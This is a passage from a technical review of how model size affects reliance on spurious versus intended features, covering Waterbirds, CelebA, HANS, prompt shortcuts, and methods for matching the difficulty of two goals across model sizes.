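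The method of testing may also help explain why direct questioning showed large gains with size while Tülu 3's correlations showed no clear trend. Direct questions favour a large model that can search a list or do arithmetic when asked. Fine-tuning gives every model many examples of the feature, so a small model can catch up on anything it merely failed to report.

### Which measures can be compared across sizes

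Winner rates are the safest measure because they record only which feature a model followed. They still need separate counts for runs that learned neither feature, and any threshold for a "flat" result has to scale with the model's outputs. Ranks are also comparable across models, but they don't show the size of the gap. Contrasts within a model, such as Murray and colleagues' comparison of prompts with and without a trigger, remove general differences in behaviour between models. But a contrast in percentages can shrink just because one of the two rates is near 0% or 100%.

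Log-odds need rescaling because they also reflect a model's overall confidence. One solution is to divide a model's margin on conflict cases by its margin on cases where the features agree. In this invented example, each feature adds its own contribution to the log-odds.

| | Language contributes | Code contributes | Margin when they agree | Margin when they conflict | Conflict ÷ agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
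| Small model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Large model, more confident | 16 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Large model, smaller relative gap | 16 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 0.33 |

The second model's conflict margin is twice the first's because both features' contributions doubled. The third model's margin is also larger than the first's, even though code has half as much influence as language, up from a quarter in the first model. The ratio correctly stays the same for the second model and changes for the third. Using the ratio also works for the probe calculation above, where doubling the length of every activation would multiply all the margins by four. This adjustment assumes that the features' contributions are additive, which is only approximately true for probes and less certain for fine-tuned models.

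Comparing raw bits has a similar problem, because a large model may need fewer of them to learn any new feature. In an earlier example, the intended feature took 300 more bits than the spurious one in a small model and 80 more in a large one. Suppose an unrelated reference feature takes 200 bits in the small model and 40 in the large one. The gap then grows from 1.5 times the reference to 2 times. A different reference could give the opposite answer if its bit count falls less with model size, so an experimenter should use several.

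## Spurious correlations in ordinary datasets as models grow

Most research on model size and spurious features uses datasets in which the two features usually agree but sometimes don't. The standard example is Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. The classifier has to identify the type of bird, so the bird is the intended feature and the background is the spurious one. The table shows the number of training images for each combination of bird type and background.

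| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

Unlike the Spanish and code example, this training set has images in all four cells. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the images and wrong on all 240 exceptions. Its average error would look low, so researchers calculate the error for each group and report the highest, called the worst-group error, which would be 100% for this classifier. Some papers instead report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group.

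### Wider models and rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020) tested whether larger models do better on the worst group when training already compensates for its rarity. They weighted each image by the inverse of its group's share of the data. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The background no longer predicts the label, so a classifier that can't memorise images gains nothing by using the background.

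They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. They trained a ten-layer image network on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network and trained a linear classifier on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs.

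| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error, small models | Worst-group error, large models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 combinations) | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have preferred the large ones. Without upweighting of the rare groups, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Size therefore made little difference to worst-group error in ordinary training, but the larger models lost the benefit of upweighting.

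Subsampling worked better. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and fewer than 5% of the Waterbirds images. Larger models then did better on the worst group, and one reached a worst-group error of 15.1% on CelebA. But subsampling removes the spurious correlation from the data, so this result doesn't show which of two equally predictive features a large model would learn.

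### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain the harm from size as follows.

1. A large model can reach zero training error with either feature, because it can memorise the examples that the feature gets wrong.
2. If it uses the spurious feature, it has to memorise the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.
3. If it uses the intended feature, it has to memorise the examples in which that feature is too noisy to read.
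4. Training favours the solution that requires less memorisation.
5. Memorising an example doesn't help with new ones, so a model that uses the spurious feature gets new exceptions wrong.

A small model can't memorise the training examples that don't fit the spurious correlation. If those examples carry extra weight, getting them wrong adds a lot to the loss, so the model does better by learning the intended feature.

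An experiment tested this with 3,000 synthetic examples, of which 10% were exceptions to the spurious correlation. At the noise levels used, the best rule based on the intended feature gets about 16% of examples wrong, or about 480, while a rule based on the spurious feature gets only the 300 exceptions wrong. A model that relies on the spurious feature therefore has fewer examples to memorise. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When half the examples were exceptions, relying on the spurious feature would have meant memorising 1,500 of them, and larger models did better than small ones. Replacing the spurious feature with noise also stopped larger models from doing worse.

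They also proved a version of this for linear classifiers with extra noise dimensions, which allow the classifier to memorise individual examples. Training converges to the classifier with the smallest weights among those that fit the data perfectly, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions if the classifier uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the intended one. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the spurious feature has very little noise, a large enough classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds, where about one image in 20 is an exception.

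The linear case also explains why upweighting fails. If a classifier can fit every example and is trained until it makes no errors, it converges to the same solution with or without the example weights. A strong penalty on large parameters reduced the harm from increasing model size, although on CelebA the best model was still a small one.

This can happen even when the spurious feature is no easier to learn than the intended one. In the simulation, the two features are equally easy and differ only in noise. The spurious rule is right 90% of the time and the intended one 84%, so the large models relied on the more predictive feature. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that size might also do harm when the intended feature is accurate but complex, which would make it harder to learn than the spurious one, but they left that case to future work.

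### Larger pretrained models

Later studies found a more favourable trend. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image networks and BERT models of various depths and widths without weighting the groups. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network's worst-group error was about 18% lower than an 18-layer network's. Size made little difference on CelebA, or on any of the datasets when models started from random weights.

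This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because Sagawa and colleagues also found that size did no harm without upweighting. The studies still differ on Waterbirds, where larger models improved in only one of them. Pretraining alone can't explain this, since both studies used pretrained networks there. But Sagawa and colleagues enlarged only the classifier on top of one fixed network, which added room to memorise without adding any information about the birds, whereas a larger pretrained network may also represent the birds better.

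How researchers balance the data still affects the trend. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters, using several methods that give each label equal influence without using the spurious feature. With a suitable method, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points among models that fit the training data perfectly, and by up to 40 points among models that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, the trend was flat or negative. The clearest declines were on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is a mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

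The suitable method depends on whether the rare group is in the larger or smaller class. Discarding images from the larger class helps on CelebA because the blond men are in the smaller class. On Waterbirds, it would cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA and CivilComments, it initially helped to show examples from the smaller class more often, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the few rare examples, which resembles the memorisation that Sagawa and colleagues described.

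### Learning from a few exceptions

Large models can also learn a general rule from the exceptions. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was deciding whether one sentence implies another. Its conflict test, HANS, contains word-overlap pairs like the one about the lawyer and the judge. The second was recognising paraphrases, and its conflict test, PAWS, contains sentence pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings.

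| Model | Ordinary implication test | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base (340 million versus 110 million) and scored 9 points higher on HANS. The gains were smaller on PAWS, and the larger RoBERTa did slightly worse, though its results varied a lot between runs.

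The implication training set has about 393,000 pairs, including 727 exceptions like those in HANS. Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of non-implication pairs, starting with those that shared the most words. When they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, and RoBERTa-large did only slightly better. The larger models' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from learning more from the exceptions, and may not carry over to training data without them.

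The difference between HANS and PAWS probably reflects how hard each intended feature is to learn. When the researchers trained models directly on examples from the conflict tests, all the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with almost 12,000 examples. This experiment comes close to measuring extractability, but only for the intended feature.

BERT-base reached its final accuracy on ordinary pairs after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. As with the synthetic data, comparing model sizes after a short training run could therefore be misleading.

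### Does pretraining make the intended feature easier to read?

One way to test whether a network has learned the intended feature is to keep the network fixed, discard its last layer, and train a new linear classifier on images in which the two features are unrelated. The new classifier is in effect a linear probe for the intended feature. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, did this for many image networks and scored each probe by its accuracy on the worst group.

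After ordinary fine-tuning on Waterbirds, a pretrained 50-layer network had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, which rose to 91.1% with a new last layer. Without fine-tuning on Waterbirds, the same pretrained network reached 88.2% with a new last layer. A larger network pretrained on a bigger image collection reached 94%, partly because that collection has categories for many of the same birds. A 50-layer network that started from random weights did much worse. So pretraining makes bird type easier to read from the network's features, and ordinary fine-tuning adds little on this dataset.

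How reliably a network can identify the bird type could matter because, by Sagawa and colleagues' counting argument, networks favour the feature that leaves fewer training images to memorise. If a network can identify the bird type in only 90% of training images, relying on it leaves about 480 to memorise, twice the number whose background doesn't match the bird. At 97%, only about 140 are left, so relying on the bird type takes less memorisation than relying on the background. This is a rough extension of their argument, and testing it would require measuring how often networks of each size can identify the bird type.

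Izmailov and colleagues' stronger networks also differ in design and pretraining data, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. In a fine-tuned 50-layer network, they found that a linear classifier could decode the background with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, almost the same as for bird type. Although the two features were about equally decodable by this measure, the network still relied on the background enough to get many exceptions wrong. No published study appears to have measured how many examples networks of different sizes need to learn each feature on these datasets.

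Exceptions to the correlation in the training data also matter. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) revisited the images that join a digit to a photograph and found that a new last layer could recover the harder feature with high accuracy if the correlation was below 100% or the difference in complexity was less extreme. When both features predict every label and one is far simpler, the network may represent the harder one less well.

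### Models with billions of parameters

The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), covers 194 models that match images to captions, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It tested them without fine-tuning on ImageNet (ordinary object recognition), CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the task is to distinguish city cars from country cars, and the two spurious features are the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The last column below comes from groups of models that differ only in size.

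| Test | Rank correlation with parameter count | Average change when only size increases |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | −4.2 points |

The decline on UrbanCars is less certain than the average suggests. It comes from 26 comparisons among 11 groups of models, so many of the comparisons share a model. From the smallest to the largest model in each group, accuracy fell in all five groups from the SigLIP family, which share a training collection. In the other six groups, it rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell sharply in one. The effect of size may therefore depend on the model family or its training data. Across all 194 models, the amount of training data (correlation 0.41) predicted UrbanCars accuracy better than model size did.

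In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted patterns, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers. The pattern affected 10% or 90% of the examples. Larger models may have been more robust to these patterns overall, but the researchers call this inconclusive.

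### Worst-group error and the ease gap

The features in these datasets aren't equally predictive, which is one reason a trend in worst-group error isn't a trend in the ease gap. In Waterbirds, bird type determines the label, and the background matches it 95% of the time. In CelebA, gender predicts the label much less well. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, while one that called no one blond would be right on 85%. Gender is still useful because only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can improve its accuracy by requiring stronger evidence of blond hair in a man. The size trend on CelebA therefore reflects how models combine a strong cue with a weak one more than which of the two they adopt.

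General ability also affects worst-group error. A model that recognises cars better will make fewer mistakes in every group, including the worst, even if it relies on the background as much as before. Sarridis and colleagues found signs of this on UrbanCars. Larger models tended to be more accurate both when the two spurious features agreed with the label and when both conflicted with it, but the correlation between size and accuracy was stronger in the first case (0.52) than in the second (0.16).

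A model can reach zero training error by learning a rule from the exceptions or by memorising them, so training accuracy doesn't show which it did. A larger model may be better at both, so its worst-group error could rise or fall even if neither feature becomes easier or harder to extract.

How easy a feature is to learn still seems to matter in such datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models relied almost exclusively on the spurious feature when it was simple, such as background brightness, and had especially low worst-group accuracy as a result.

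### Shortcuts planted in prompts

Testing models with prompts avoids some of these problems, because a few labelled examples can fit two rules equally well and the model can't store exceptions in its weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four examples of a task such as judging whether a review is positive. They added a meaningless word or sentence to the examples with one label, then added it to test texts with a different label. A model that relied on the addition would mislabel those texts.

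They concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The next table shows their results for OPT, a family of language models, averaged across three datasets of reviews and one dataset of offensive posts.

| Parameters | Accuracy without the shortcut | Drop, added word | Drop, added sentence | Accuracy left, added word | Accuracy left, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 | 75.3% | 54.5% |
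| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 | 71.1% | 57.1% |

With the added word, only the largest model clearly does worse. With the added sentence, the largest model loses the most accuracy but still ends up more accurate than the smallest, because it started higher. The paper's other comparison, between two sizes of GPT-2, is less informative. The smaller model was about 50% accurate on reviews before the researchers added anything, so it hadn't learned the intended task from the prompt either.

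A larger model may also be better at learning any new rule from four examples. Models know a lot about sentiment before they see the prompt, but they can learn what the added word means only from the prompt. Better learning from prompts would then increase the use of the shortcut, even if the shortcut became no easier relative to sentiment. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how quickly each model learned the shortcut by itself.

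Small models generally limit this kind of comparison. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* used prompts with 16 examples that fit two rules, but it mainly compared two versions of GPT-3 because smaller models often did no better than chance on tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. On that task, the original version tended to follow surface features such as shared words. The other version, which had different pretraining data and extra training to follow instructions, consistently followed whether one sentence implied the other.

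## How to match the difficulty of two goals

A large model may follow the intended goal more often than a small one just because that goal is easier for it to learn. Making the two goals equally hard to learn at every model size would rule out that explanation. Most of the methods that work come from experiments on images, where an experimenter can enlarge, shrink or blur a feature without changing what it predicts.

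### Equal predictivity is not enough

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) matched several features on predictivity but not on ease. The researchers drew simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation could each take three values, and trained networks on images in which all four properties changed together. Each feature predicted the label perfectly and had the same number of categories, but the networks still preferred colour. Two of the three kinds of network classified by colour almost every time and scored at chance, one in three, on the other features. The third also relied mainly on colour but learned a little about the other features. The ranking barely changed across ten sets of starting weights, and when the researchers left colour out, the networks preferred size.

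A similar experiment used photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks had probably found another feature that nobody had labelled. The same could happen with two carefully matched goals, so a conflict test should also check that the two goals together account for the model's answers.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, also controlled how easy the features were to learn. They used ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. For each of nine datasets, they divided the features into five pairs. Each pair defined a class, and every training image in that class contained both features. Across the nine datasets, each feature was paired with every other exactly once. They trained an 18-layer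 image network on each dataset, then showed it images that combined features from different classes.

Wolff and Wolff found that the network more often preferred features that covered more pixels, whatever their type. When they swapped the pixel counts of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. Among features with about the same number of pixels, the network showed no strong preference for colour, shape or texture. So an apparent preference for one kind of feature can disappear once the features are equally easy to learn. But pixel count, which worked as a proxy for ease in these drawings, may not work in others, and Wolff and Wolff tested only one size of network.

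### A procedure

With models of several sizes and two goals, an experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. Train every size on each goal alone, and drop the pair if any size fails to learn either goal.
2. Measure how easily each size learns each goal, using the training method of the main experiment.
3. Adjust one goal until the two measurements agree, without changing how well it predicts the label or reward.
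4. Train on data in which the goals always agree, using many random seeds, and test the model on both kinds of conflict case.
5. Swap which goal counts as intended.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every size.

The experimenter should check that every model can learn each goal alone, using the same high passing score for every size. The older network in Lovering and colleagues' study would have failed this check on nine of the 20 pairs. If only the smallest model fails, the experimenter has to drop the pair or start the comparison at a larger size.

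Lovering and colleagues measured minimum description length (MDL) by fine-tuning the whole model. This is useful here because the aim is to equalise the difficulty the model will face in training. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent measure is the number of episodes an agent needs to reach a set reward when only one of the goals is rewarded.

A measurement of one goal's difficulty should hold the other goal constant. Lovering and colleagues could do this for the intended feature in two ways. They could train the model to distinguish examples with both features from counterexamples, which have only the other feature, or to distinguish examples with only the intended feature from examples with neither. The two methods gave similar values on their artificial sequences. If the methods disagree, the difficulty of one goal depends on whether the other is present, and a single number can't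 describe how well the two are matched.

Another measure, which takes less compute, is the number of passes through the data before training converges. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that networks learned a low-level pattern in fewer than 100 passes, needed far more to learn symbols, and favoured the low-level pattern when both were present. This measure depends on the learning rate, which researchers often change with model size.

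Measures of a model's activations are riskier. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a four-layer network that learned to output two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The activations in the last hidden layer formed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature's values, and the hard feature had little effect on the main directions of variation. An experimenter who matched features by how far they shift the activations could find a large gap between these two, even though the network had learned to output both.

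**Adjusting ease.** Several kinds of adjustment have worked in at least one experiment.

| Adjustment | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint: draw a feature with more pixels | Networks choose it more often | Wolff and Wolff |
| Variation: vary the hue of a coloured circle | Networks choose it less often | Wolff and Wolff |
| Nesting: pass a feature through more layers of a random network | Networks rely on it less | Hermann and colleagues |
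| Position: put a dollar sign first in the prompt instead of second | Its MDL falls from 127 to 107 | Cruz and colleagues |
| Intensity: make every sentence of a passage an egregious lie | A fine-tuned model relies more on lying | The Redwood study |

These adjustments also work on photographs. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour. Each change made networks more accurate on birds whose background didn't match the label, even though backgrounds matched labels as often as before. They didn't try to make bird and background equally easy to learn, but an experimenter could do so by tuning these changes.

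Too large an adjustment can change more than a feature's difficulty. If the hue of blue circles varies so much that some look green, and green belongs to another class, colour becomes less predictive as well as harder to learn. Shrinking a feature can make it disappear, as the lines did in the colour-and-shape mazes. Training on the adjusted goal alone should reveal both problems, because the model's final accuracy would fall.

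The test images need the same care as the training images. Wolff and Wolff also examined a popular test by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which gives an object of one class the texture of another and covers the background with that texture too. Of the images that a 50-layer network assigned to either the shape's class or the texture's class, it classified 21.4% by shape. The share rose to 66.3% when Wolff and Wolff masked the texture outside the object, and to 87.7% when they also halved the object's size. The network was the same throughout, so the apparent change in preference came entirely from the changes to the test images.

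An experimenter can check whether two goals are matched in difficulty by swapping which goal the counterexamples support. Suppose a model needs 20 counterexamples to follow goal A over goal B, but 200 to follow B over A. Either the goals are poorly matched or the model has a preference that difficulty doesn't explain. This check requires counterexamples in the training set. If every training example fits both goals, swapping their names changes only the scoring, and 30% for one goal becomes 70% for the other. The experimenter should compare the numbers of counterexamples and not only their share of the data, because the Redwood study found that the number was what mattered.

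Reversing which values of the two features occur together also helps. In the Redwood study, this changed which feature the network learned for some pairs, such as confidence and mood, so someone who tests only one arrangement could mistake an effect of that arrangement for a general preference.

Two features that are exactly equal in difficulty can be used to check the method. Qiu and colleagues' synthetic data can provide such a pair because it uses parities, which are products of chosen input entries. Two parities of four entries each, taken from different parts of the input, are equally hard for a fully connected network of any size, because swapping the two sets of entries leaves the learning problem unchanged. Averaged over enough seeds, the network must therefore follow each feature half the time. If it seems to follow one of them 60% of the time, something is wrong with the training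 or the scoring. Pretrained language models have no such exact symmetry, but two invented words inserted in the same place would come close to it.

### The same data or a new match at each size

An experiment that trains every model on the same data measures P(g(N), N), where the ease gap g(N) changes with model size N. Matching the difficulty of the goals again at each size keeps the gap at zero, so the experiment measures P(0, N) instead.

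Matching the difficulty of two goals is unsuitable for predicting what a larger model will learn from a particular dataset. Large models may follow intended goals because those goals become easier for them to learn, and matching removes this effect. Goals in real training data also aren't matched in difficulty. To make such a prediction, a developer should train models of several sizes on the dataset without adjusting the difficulty of either goal.

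The matched experiment helps explain the trend and judge how far it will extend. If larger models do better only because the difficulty gap between the two goals shrinks, the improvement should stop once the gap has closed, and there should be none for pairs whose gap doesn't shrink, such as two features that even a small model detects easily. If larger models prefer the intended goal even at equal difficulty, they should do better on those pairs too. Two datasets could show the same trend up to today's largest models and then diverge, and only the matched experiment would give a reason to expect that.

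The experimenter can answer both questions with one set of runs by training every model size at every setting. In this invented example, the experimenter weakens the spurious feature in two steps, and each step doubles the relative extractability, MDL(spurious)/MDL(intended), in both models.

| Spurious feature | Small model: ratio | Small model: follows intended goal | Large model: ratio | Large model: follows intended goal |
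|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/4 | 30% | 1 | 60% |
| Weakened once | 1/2 | 41% | 2 | 71% |
| Weakened twice | 1 | 54% | 4 | 80% |

On any one dataset, the large model follows the intended goal 26 to 30 percentage points more often. At equal difficulty, where both ratios are 1, the figures are 54% and 60%, a difference of 6 points. This matched comparison uses different data for the two models, so the weakening might have affected the result. The experimenter can check this by training both models at every setting. If the weakening had no effect, the difference should be similar wherever the two models' ratios are equal.

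### Estimating the preference without an exact match

Matching each pair at each size takes a lot of tuning. The alternative is to use many pairs of varying difficulty, most of them unmatched, and fit a line for each size:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log₂(MDL(spurious) / MDL(intended))

Here P is the share of runs that follow the intended goal. The slope b is how much the log-odds rise each time the ratio doubles. When the two goals are equally easy, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the log-odds equal the intercept a, which measures the model's bias toward the intended goal.

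The figures in the table follow this formula with a slope of 0.5. An experimenter with only the first row could calculate the small model's matched figure in three steps.

1. The log-odds of 30% are log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85.
2. A ratio of 1/4 is two doublings below 1, so moving to equal difficulty adds 2 × 0.5 = 1.
3. The result is 0.15, which corresponds to 54%.

The large model's ratio is already 1, so it still follows the intended goal 60% of the time. The ease gap therefore accounts for about 24 points of the original 30-point difference. Adjusting the large model instead gives nearly the same answer. At the small model's ratio of 1/4, the large model would follow the intended goal 36% of the time, again about 6 points more than the small model.

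This approach also mostly avoids the choice between ratios and differences, because a ratio of 1 always means a difference of 0. Adding the same number of bits to both MDLs, as a shared first block does, doesn't change where they are equal. The choice still affects the estimated slope, so it matters more when few pairs lie near equality.

Cruz and colleagues fitted a similar logistic curve to the rewards on conflict prompts, but they had MDL values from only one model size, so they could not compare intercepts across sizes.

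The result depends heavily on the slope. If the small model's slope were 0.3 instead of 0.5, its matched figure would be 44%, and the ease gap would account for 14 points of the 30-point rise. With a slope of 0.7, the figure would be 63%, and the small model would have the stronger preference for the intended goal. The slope therefore needs to be measured separately for each model size, using pairs on both sides of equal difficulty so that the experimenter doesn't have to extrapolate.

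Errors in measuring ease flatten the slope, which also distorts the estimate. If measurement error makes up a fifth of the variation in the measured log-ratios, a true slope of 0.5 will look like 0.4 on average. The small model's matched figure is then 49%, and the part of the rise that ease doesn't explain appears to be 11 points instead of 6. If ease is harder to measure in small models, this error alone could create a size trend. Measuring each MDL several times would show how large the errors are.

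The goal labeled "intended" also has to be the same kind of feature in every pair, such as content rather than style. If the experimenter assigns that label at random, preferences for content and for style cancel out, and the intercept is close to zero at every model size.

If each run is recorded only as a win for one goal or the other, separating win rates of 30% and 60% by two standard errors takes about 20 runs per model size, and separating 54% from 60% takes about 540. Recording the margin of each win would reduce the number of runs needed. More seeds can't make up for having too few pairs, because a few unusual features could determine the whole line.

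### How far adjustments go in a language model

The Redwood study gives some idea of how well these methods would work on text. Raising the intensity of the losing feature moved fine-tuning results toward it by about 3.7 nats on average. The shift was larger for near ties (6.7 nats) than for well-separated pairs (2.2), and it changed the winner in 58% of near ties. But the decisive contests had margins of 10 to 30 nats, so adjusting intensity can finish matching two similar features but isn't enough to match very unequal ones.

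The adjustment moved linear probes by only about 0.22 nats and changed the winner in only one of 663 contests. An experimenter who checked the adjustment with a probe would conclude that it had failed, even when it had changed what the fine-tuned model learned. Weakening the winning feature might have a larger effect, for example by using leetspeak in one sentence instead of the whole passage.

Matching can also cause runs to collapse, meaning that the model gives the same answer to nearly every input. This happened in about 40% of fine-tuning runs when two features were almost equally strong. A collapsed model is right on one kind of conflict case and wrong on the other, so it scores 50% and pulls the average toward 50%. Suppose 80% of the runs that don't collapse learn the intended feature. If 40% of all runs collapse, the average score is 68%, and if 10% collapse, it is 77%. So if large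 models collapse less often than small ones, the average would rise with size even if the preference between the features stayed the same.

Collapsed runs are easy to find because the model also fails on cases where both features agree. Excluding them on that basis doesn't directly favour either goal, unlike the one-sided filter in Cruz and colleagues' study. The collapse rate should still appear beside the results, because the remaining runs may not be comparable if it differs a lot between model sizes. Fitting a line through many pairs reduces this problem, since most of the pairs don't have to be near ties.

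The authors also tried adding a third cell of the grid to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature. In the earlier example, this could mean adding Spanish prose labelled as prose, and testing on English code. The added data moved nearly every contest 10 to 20 nats toward the intended feature, and the model handled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. But the method failed consistently when the original gap was more than about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying, and the added data had almost no effect when the spurious feature was leetspeak.

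With three cells of equal size, the spurious feature gives the right label in only two thirds of the examples. The goals are then no longer equally predictive, so adding a third cell isn't strictly a way of matching difficulty. It could still help an experimenter choose pairs, because if a third cell can't get the model to follow the intended feature, changing the intensity is unlikely to do so.

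### Equal effort and equal ability in agents

A goal can be easy for an agent to detect but take a lot of effort to reach. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) equalised the effort in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, to walk to a goal square on a text map. One map had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

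That figure shows an attraction to the key only if the agent would have chosen each route about equally often without the key. Arghal and colleagues therefore paired each map with a copy that had no key. The agent's paths differed substantially between the two versions, and it reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%). On another kind of map, which didn't offer two equal routes, the agent picked up a useless key in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. A goal that takes extra steps to reach can therefore influence an agent's moves even if the agent rarely reaches it.

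They also reflected, rotated and transposed their ordinary maps, and swapped the start and the goal. These changes preserve the length of the shortest path, and none significantly affected the agent's performance. An experiment with two goals could use the same changes to make each goal appear equally often in each position, so that a tendency to turn right would not be mistaken for a preference for one goal.

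Ability can also differ between sizes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's reward with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual reward − random reward) / (reward with full use of its abilities − random reward)

In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. Researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block on its own, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as accurately in the full task. Models often built shorter towers than the simulated ones because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of the task.

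The same correction could help with coins and mazes. Suppose a random agent collects 20% of coins. A small agent is capable of collecting 60% but collects 45%, while a large one is capable of collecting 95% but collects 65%. The large agent collects more coins, but the corrected scores are 0.63 for the small agent and 0.60 for the large one, so both use about the same share of their ability. The correction accounts for how well an agent can carry out a goal, but not for how easily it could have learned that goal from reward, so it can't replace matching.

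### Testing each cue separately

When two features are too different to match, researchers can measure a model's response to each one by itself. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference score can hide how well a model recognises either cue. A model that answers by shape on 8% of images and by texture on 2% gets the same score as one that does so on 80% and 20%.

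The researchers built a set of 6,000 images from ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. Image networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% on Geirhos and colleagues' images. Textures are still easier to identify, but the two rates are proportionally much closer. The researchers measured a network's sensitivity to each cue by averaging one divided by the rank of the correct class in its list of predictions. They report both sensitivities beside the network's preference between shape and texture.

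The choice of test images reversed one trend. Kim and colleagues degraded networks by reducing the precision of their stored numbers from 32 bits to 2. On Geirhos and colleagues' images, the degraded networks seemed to rely increasingly on shape. On the balanced images, both their sensitivity to the two cues and their preference for shape fell. A size comparison could go wrong in the same way if small models are worse at recognising one of the cues, although a degraded network isn't the same as a small one.

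Each balanced image shows only one cue clearly, so the test measures how well a network recognises shape and how well it recognises texture. It doesn't measure which cue the network follows when the two conflict, so it is closer to the second step of the procedure than to the fourth.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) removes one cue at a time from ordinary images instead of making cues conflict. The paper argues that a cue can win a conflict because it is more salient, even if the model normally relies on another cue. A standard 50-layer network kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when shuffling small patches of the image destroyed local shape.

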